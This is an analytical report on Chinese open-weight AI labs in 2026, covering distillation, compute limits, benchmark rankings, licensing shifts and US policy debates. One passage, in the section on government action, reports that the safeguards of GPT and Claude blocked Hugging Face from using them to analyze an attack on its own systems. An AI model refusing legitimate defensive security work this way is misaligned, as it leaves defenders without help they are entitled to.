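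A frontier model could still help during reinforcement learning by grading the attempts. When Lambert and Brand discussed this in July 2026, Lambert dismissed it as "insanely expensive" because a large run involves tens of millions of attempts. But the cost may not be prohibitive. At the $5 per million input tokens that Thompson gives for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reading 30 million attempts of 20,000 tokens each would cost $3 million, or $15 million if the attempts were five times as long. The grader's output would cost extra. MiniMax raised $620 million in January 2026, so it could have afforded this. Lambert's stronger objections are that a frontier model would be slow enough to delay the run and might grade no better than a smaller model trained for the purpose.

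Distillation can also help a lab more cheaply by generating training tasks, which Lambert's cost argument doesn't address. According to Anthropic, some of the activity it found was meant to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. Lambert agrees that good tasks are often the hardest thing to get. DeepSeek used 85,000 of them for V3.2, so tens of thousands would be valuable to a lab that had few. This supports a modest version of Thompson's claim, in which the American model helps write the tasks but the Chinese model still has to learn from its own attempts at them.

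Lambert and Brand's simplest argument is that if distillation were enough, every lab could catch up with GLM or Kimi by training on their outputs. Nobody had caught up this way by July, although the weights of the GLM models were free to download and their MIT license allows such training. Researchers don't know how to choose the best model to use as a teacher. One of the leading open collections of reasoning examples comes from QwQ-32B, an old Qwen model, and attempts to improve on it with stronger teachers have mostly failed. This is good evidence that distillation isn't sufficient, but it doesn't show how well the leading Chinese developers would do without it.

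Beren, a researcher at the American AI company Zyphra, expects Chinese developers to manage without data from frontier models. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) calls such data a "fantastic" way to start teaching a model to reason but far from the main cause of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* predicts a temporary setback for some labs, worst for the independent ones, because large companies have other sources of data, such as ByteDance's videos and Xiaomi's records of how people use its devices. If that is right, losing access would hurt the top of the field more than the middle, because four of the five highest-ranked Chinese labs at the end of 2025 were independent startups.

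So distillation doesn't remove any of the fourteen from a count of developers that can train a good open model, but it weakens the claim that they match global competition. A lab that needs a frontier model's answers to get close to the frontier has to wait for another lab to advance it. Still, a distilled model can sometimes overtake the model it learned from. Interconnects cites Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet, which was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well.

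### American labs borrow too

If training on another company's outputs disqualified a lab, the American list would shrink as well. Thinking Machines began Inkling's fine-tuning with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Ai2 produced synthetic data for Olmo 3 using millions of hours of computing on a government supercomputer and donated cloud credits. According to Interconnects, using synthetic data from any model a lab doesn't own is arguably distillation.

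Moonshot's license permits what Thinking Machines did, but Anthropic's terms forbid what it accuses Moonshot of doing. That difference matters legally and perhaps morally, but it is irrelevant to how skilled either company is. Thompson points out that American open-model developers obey OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms and so, oddly, end up learning from Chinese models that may have learned from American ones.

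Published methods spread even more freely. Luong credits R1 with popularizing large MoE models among open developers, though it did not introduce the design, and Hugging Face says that leading Chinese labs adopted it "almost unanimously". This makes the Chinese field less varied than a list of fourteen names suggests. If the design had a serious flaw, most of the fourteen labs would share it. But training a trillion-parameter model takes more than a published method, and every lab in both countries uses ideas that others published first.

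Many of those ideas came from American companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that OpenAI and Google developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, and sees no reason to expect labs with little computing power to innovate faster than those with a lot. Lambert mentions a Moonshot engineer who said that aiming to catch up rather than push the frontier helps keep costs down. The fact that a dozen labs can reproduce a known kind of model within months therefore doesn't show that they could all have invented it.

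### Shared investors, chips and rules

Alibaba makes Qwen, is a lead investor in Moonshot, and is affiliated with Ant Group, so three of the fourteen developers are connected through it. Its investment in Moonshot is much weaker evidence of dependence than shared weights would be, because Moonshot trains its own models and competes directly with Qwen. In July 2026, Alibaba announced its largest Qwen model days after Moonshot launched K3. Interconnects compares the investment to the stakes that big American technology companies hold in AI startups, which people don't usually treat as a reason to count a startup and its investor as one developer. Ant's independence is harder to judge because its corporate connection to Alibaba is closer.

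US export controls affect every lab on the list. Luong estimates that xAI trained Grok 4, an American closed model, with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and that Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max with 1.5 × 10²⁵, or 3% as many. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department also put Z.ai on its Entity List, which limits American exports to the companies named. In January 2026, Hugging Face cited reports that Z.ai was restricting use of its service because it had too little computing power. The shortage may also encourage distillation. Interconnects describes buying answers from another company's model as a shortcut to more computing power for a lab that has money but can't get enough chips.

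The labs have found different ways around the shortage, so tighter controls would not hurt them all equally. Lambert and Brand believe that Chinese developers gained a lot of computing power in the six to nine months before July 2026, partly through smuggled chips and partly through data centers in countries such as Malaysia. The White House has accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. Other developers use Chinese chips. Baidu trained a vision model on more than 5,000 of its own Kunlun chips, and Ant reported that using domestic chips cut its training costs by about 20 percent. Meituan said in 2026 that it had trained a new LongCat model entirely on Chinese chips, which Brand thinks is very likely true.

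All of the labs are also subject to Chinese regulation. Luong writes that data security law limits the sharing of personal data between companies, and that censors keep deleting Chinese webpages that could have been used as training text. Z.ai's Tang Jie has called the country's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered". The Chinese government could also restrict open releases by every lab at once.

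The chip controls and the regulations make the number of labs less reassuring to anyone who depends on Chinese open models, even though they don't reduce it. Suppose each of twelve labs had a 10 percent chance of ending its open releases next year, independently of the others. The chance that all twelve would stop is then one in a trillion. If instead a single government decision with the same 10 percent probability would stop them all, the chance is one in ten.

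## Whether the breadth lasted through 2026

Meinhardt and colleagues warned in December 2025 that the set of most advanced Chinese models could change within months. It did, and a year later newer releases had pushed every model in their table out of the top of the rankings. The set of leading labs changed much less. Moonshot and Z.ai had the two highest-rated open models on Chatbot Arena when the brief came out, and they alternated in first place on the Intelligence Index for the first half of 2026. There was more change just below them, as Xiaomi, Tencent and several others caught up with DeepSeek and Alibaba.

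### First place changed hands, mostly between two labs

| 2026 | Best open model on the Intelligence Index | Lab | Score | Next best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | 42 | DeepSeek-V3.2 (42) |
| By February | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 47 | – |
| February | GLM-5 | Z.ai | 50 | Kimi K2.5 (47) |
| April | Kimi K2.6, MiMo V2.5 Pro | Moonshot, Xiaomi | 54 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (52) |
| June | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 51 | MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek V4 Pro (44) |
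| July | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 57 | GLM-5.2 (51) |

The drop between April and June comes from a new version of the index, on which Kimi K2.6 scored 43 instead of 54. The lead changed five times in about half a year, and Xiaomi was the only lab besides Z.ai and Moonshot to share it. The new version also changed the order of the labs. Just before Z.ai released GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were tied at 44, one point ahead of Kimi K2.6. If Artificial Analysis had switched versions a little earlier, MiniMax and DeepSeek would also have tied for first place.

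Z.ai kept up by releasing often. GLM-5, released in February, used DeepSeek's sparse attention and came within a point of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*. Z.ai had also released GLM-5.1, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 by August. GLM-5.2 scored 11 points higher than GLM-5.1, though both have 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) reports that the largest gain was on CritPt, a test of research-level physics, where the score rose 16 points to 21 percent. Longer reasoning may account for part of the improvement, because GLM-5.2 wrote about 43,000 tokens per task, compared with 26,000 for GLM-5.1.

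### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as K2, and its router sends each token to 16 of 896 experts. Moonshot says changes to the architecture, data and training made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as K2, which would mean K3 needs roughly two-fifths of the computation for the same performance.

Interconnects called K3 a true frontier model. K3 came third among all models on the Intelligence Index, second on the index of another testing firm, Vals AI, and first on a leaderboard for building web pages. Interconnects also ranked the world's labs by their best model that week and put Moonshot third, behind Anthropic and OpenAI and ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Z.ai was fifth and Alibaba eighth. These results support the phrase "match global competition" much better than anything from 2025, but only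 three of the eight labs listed are Chinese, and Alibaba was ranked for a closed model.

Early users were a little more reserved. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned that benchmarks and viral demonstrations might overstate how reliably K3 handled real work. Brand used K3 for programming and put it at the level of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5; OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6. Brand told Lambert that K3's code was simpler and easier to read than that of OpenAI's coding tool Codex, but that Codex then found unusual cases K3 had missed.

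K3 also gave up much of the price advantage that had made Chinese models popular. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured the average cost of a task on its index:

| Model | Open? | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | $1.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | $0.94 |
| GLM-5.2 | Yes | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | $0.04 |

A company can run K3 on its own hardware instead, but Brand said just loading the weights takes a whole server of Nvidia's B300 chips. Even Moonshot ran short of capacity and had to stop accepting new subscribers for a time.

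K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, has the same number of parameters. Moonshot announced it on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. Schock (2026), in *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle*, gives it 55 points on the Intelligence Index, three behind Claude Opus 5.5 and 11 ahead of K3. K3's score had fallen from 57 to 44 since July because the index had changed again.

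Raschka puts DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind the closed models when its weights came out. The lag was 95 days for K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro, so on this measure Moonshot was closer to the closed models in November 2026 than DeepSeek was in January 2025.

In late November, K3.1 Pro was well ahead of every other open model on version 5 of the Intelligence Index. This version had just come out and was the first to use mostly private test data, which developers can't train on. K3.1 Pro scored 46, Tencent's Hy4 came second with 35, and the next five models scored between 30 and 33, according to *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, Artificial Analysis' Japanese-language comparison of open models. However, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open model on Epoch AI's index of hacking skills.

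### The same five labs in July

The week after the K3 launch, Lambert and Brand redid their ranking from the end of 2025.

| Tier | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot | Moonshot, Z.ai |
| Close competitors | Z.ai, MiniMax | DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax |

This was a quick exchange at the end of a podcast, with less support than the written rankings. MiniMax's place was based partly on a forecast. Lambert doubted that the company was still trying to build frontier models, while Brand expected it to surprise people by the end of the year with a model of more than a trillion parameters. MiniMax's entry in the early December standings had only 428 billion parameters.

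DeepSeek and Alibaba had each dropped a tier. Lambert said that the smaller "Flash" version of DeepSeek's V4 was far more popular than the Pro version, and that Alibaba's biggest models had never been as good for their size as its small ones.

The two counted seven or eight labs in the whole Chinese field, the five above plus Xiaomi, Ant and Meituan. They thought Ant's Ling models and Meituan's LongCat were very strong and probably valuable inside those companies, but neither had caught on with outside developers. Good models had become more common, but users had not spread out across them to the same extent. In a separate overview of the year's trends, Interconnects called the open frontier "brutally competitive" and adoption "brutally concentrated".

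### How Xiaomi and Tencent caught up

Xiaomi rose fastest. Four months after its first large open model, its trillion-parameter MiMo V2.5 Pro was level with Kimi K2.6 at the top of the Intelligence Index. All ten of the highest-scoring open models that April were Chinese. The combined score doesn't show how far the open models trailed GPT-5.5 on the hardest tests, which best separate the strongest models. On CritPt, the three best open models solved between 4 and 12 percent of the problems, and GPT-5.5 solved 27 percent. On difficult tasks in a computer terminal, Artificial Analysis measured 43 to 46 percent for the open models and 61 percent for GPT-5.5.

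Tencent was well behind in July, when it released Hy3, a model with 295 billion parameters. Hy3 scored 41 on the Intelligence Index, 16 points below K3, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (max) vs. Hy3*. But Brand named Tencent as a wild card that month because it had new leadership and a competent new model, and guessed that a big release might follow by the end of the year.

About five weeks later, on 29 August, Tencent published a preview of Hy4 with 770 billion parameters, 49 billion of them active. Willison (2026) remarked on the big increase in size. In Tencent's own comparison with K3, evaluators preferred the preview's work 51 percent of the time and K3's 41 percent of the time, and the rest were ties. A developer's test of its own product is weak evidence, though Tencent's *Hy4 Preview* openly describes the model's faults, such as thinking for too long about complex tasks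 and checking its own work too often.

Better evidence came in November, when Tencent's Hy4 joined Artificial Analysis' *大型开放权重 AI 模型比较(>150B)*, a Chinese-language ranking of large open models. Hy4 was not yet listed on 17 November but was in second place four days later. Tencent had kept its best language models closed in 2025, so Hy4 reflected a change in policy as well as quality.

### Licenses became stricter at the top

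Brand also pointed out that Tencent had released its summer model under Apache 2.0, without its old regional bans. Most of the leading labs instead made their licenses more restrictive. Most of the 2026 license terms in the table come from an October lecture by Lambert.

| Lab | Main license in 2025 | Terms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Modified MIT; large products must credit the model | Kimi K3: hosting companies with revenue above $20 million need a separate agreement |
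| MiniMax | MIT for M2 | M3: separate agreement above $20 million a year, plus a list of forbidden uses |
| Z.ai | MIT | GLM-5.2: MIT. GLM-5.3: security review for companies above $10 billion |
| Alibaba | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 for most open Qwen models, a custom license for Qwen3.8-Max |
| DeepSeek | MIT | MIT |
| Xiaomi | MIT | MIT |
| Tencent | Custom, with whole countries excluded | Apache 2.0 for the summer model |

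The new conditions mostly affect companies that would sell access to a model in competition with its developer. Someone who runs Kimi K3 privately can still do nearly everything the old license allowed. Nobody has tested many of these clauses in court. But by the fall, every lab in Lambert and Brand's top group of five except DeepSeek had a flagship with extra conditions. A count limited to models under standard permissive licenses would therefore leave out the latest flagships of Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and Alibaba, even though anyone can download all four.

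Developers also took longer to publish the weights of some of the biggest models. Lambert recalled that Chinese labs used to publish weights within hours or days of finishing a model, or a week at most. Moonshot promised to release K3's weights 11 days after launch, and K3.1 Pro's came out after 12 days. A model is closed during such a delay, though it is no less open once the weights are published.

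### Alibaba opened one flagship

Alibaba went back and forth on releasing open weights. In February it released Qwen3.5 with open weights. It then kept Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.7-Max closed, but released the weights of two less capable Qwen3.6 models with 27 billion and 35 billion parameters. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* described this as a shift from open to closed models. The weekend after Moonshot launched K3, Alibaba announced that the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 would have open weights.

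Qwen3.8-Max launched on 3 August, and Quartz (2026) reported that the weights would follow the next week, which would be the first time Alibaba had opened a model of that size. Alibaba followed through, and by November outside companies such as Fireworks and DigitalOcean were running the model on their own servers, which they could hardly do without the weights. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* puts the model second among open models on the Intelligence Index, with 58 points.

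Alibaba's change of policy lasted for one flagship. In mid-November, according to Bloomberg, it launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights. Alibaba may still publish them later, as Moonshot does, but its releases over the year suggest that it decides model by model. The timing of the Qwen3.8 announcement suggests that competition from Moonshot probably influenced the decision to release that model's weights. If so, a strong open rival can push a large company to publish, but the effect could fade once the company thinks it has a clear lead or enough paying customers.

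### What the two governments did

Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in July, about two days after the K3 launch, and Interconnects took his speech as a direct commitment to open source. As far as its writer knew, no senior Chinese leader had spoken publicly about open-source AI before. Interconnects inferred that Beijing was following the risks closely and didn't consider current models dangerous enough to hold back. The timing makes this plausible, but Webster thought the government had not yet decided how to balance openness with security. The large releases that followed, from Alibaba and Tencent in August to Moonshot in November, show that no general ban came into force.

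American officials considered several ways to keep Chinese models out of the country. Interconnects quotes an Axios report about discussions in 2025:

- The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would effectively have cut off American access without a license.
- Two security offices considered an advisory that would have discouraged American companies from using the labs' technology.
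- The White House considered an order allowing companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach.
- Commerce also circulated draft rules based on its powers over domestic supply chains.

The debate revived after K3. In September, Mozilla wrote that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". Lambert was more worried about a "shadow ban", in which companies stop using the models for fear of punishment, even though no rule forbids using them.

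Both Lambert and Brand opposed restrictions, partly on security grounds. Brand cited Hugging Face, which had tried to use GPT and Claude to analyze an attack on its systems. The models' safeguards blocked the work, so the company used a GLM model. A ban would deny American defenders such tools while attackers elsewhere kept them. It would do little directly to stop Chinese labs from publishing their models, but the indirect effect could be larger. Z.ai and others publish partly to win foreign customers, so a lab shut out of the American market would have less reason to give its best model away.

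### Nine or ten labs near the open frontier in December

Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which Raschka also used, is the most convenient basis for a new count. It relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In the simplest form of the theory, a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty b with probability

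P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

If the two are equal, the chance is one half. A model that solves tasks most others fail gets a high ability estimate, even if it has no scores on the older tests. One drawback is that new results can shift the estimates for models that haven't changed.

The table gives each Chinese lab's highest-ranked model in the early December version of *Vergleich großer KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (>150B)*, Artificial Analysis' German-language ranking of open models with more than 150 billion parameters. The November scores for the same models come from the Japanese version, *大規模オープンウェイトAIモデルの比較(>150B)*, as it stood on 21 November.

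| Lab | Model | Early December | 21 November | Total parameters | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 337 | 341 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
| Tencent | Hy4 | 326 | 327 | 774 billion | 50 billion |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash | 321 | 324 | 552 billion | 16 billion |
| Baidu | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview | 321 | – | 280 billion | 14 billion |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 318 | 321 | 1 trillion | 42 billion |
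| MiniMax | M3.1-Flash | 317 | 318 | 428 billion | 23 billion |
| Ant Group | Ling 3.1 Flash | 316 | 322 | 560 billion | 25 billion |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8 | 316 | 318 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3-Flash | 314 | 319 | 320 billion | 18 billion |
| StepFun | Step 5 Preview | – | 318 | 600 billion | 27 billion |

Kimi K3.1 Pro was 31 points behind the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. A lab counts here as near the open frontier if its best open model is within the same distance of Kimi, which means a score of at least 306. Nine Chinese labs meet that standard in the December table. StepFun makes ten, because its model was level with Alibaba's and MiniMax's in November, and their scores fell by only a point or two by December.

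The rule matters a great deal, as it did for the 2025 count.

| Standard on the Progress Index, early December 2026 | Chinese labs |
|---|---|
| Within 10 points of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1 (Moonshot) |
| Above the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo (323) | 2 (Moonshot, Tencent) |
| Within 20 points of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 6 (also DeepSeek, Baidu, Xiaomi, MiniMax) |
| Within 31 points of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 9, or 10 with StepFun |

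The exact order below Tencent means little, because eight of the labs are within 12 points of each other and Ling's score fell six points in about two weeks with no change to the model. Z.ai is probably better than its last place suggests, because its larger GLM-5.3, which scored 323 in November, isn't among the 12 entries in the December table.

Baidu's place is the least certain. Artificial Analysis lists ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview as a model with downloadable weights, but only Baidu offers it as a service, and Baidu had kept its previous flagship closed. Without Baidu, the count is eight, or nine with StepFun. Treating Ant as part of Alibaba would lower it by one more. On the other hand, the table has only 12 entries, two of them from DeepSeek, so it can't include every developer. Meituan, which trained a LongCat model on Chinese chips in the summer, is absent, as are Huawei, ByteDance and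 RedNote. Any of them could have a model just below the table's cut-off but still above 306.

The field near the open frontier seems to have widened since the Stanford brief. Applying the same rule to Epoch AI's scores for December 2025 gives at least four Chinese labs: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Epoch AI's index is different and covers fewer labs, so the comparison is rough. Eight of the ten labs now near the frontier were on the brief's list of thirteen, including Tencent, Baidu and StepFun, none of which had an open language model close to the best in 2025. The other two, Xiaomi and Ant, were among the companies the brief left out. Baichuan, 01.AI and BAAI are still missing.

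Most of these labs are close to each other but not to the best closed models. Ergo was about six months behind the closed models, so any model with a lower score must have been at least that far behind. That includes the listed models of every Chinese lab in the December table except Moonshot and Tencent. Tencent's lag was between Moonshot's three months and Ergo's six.
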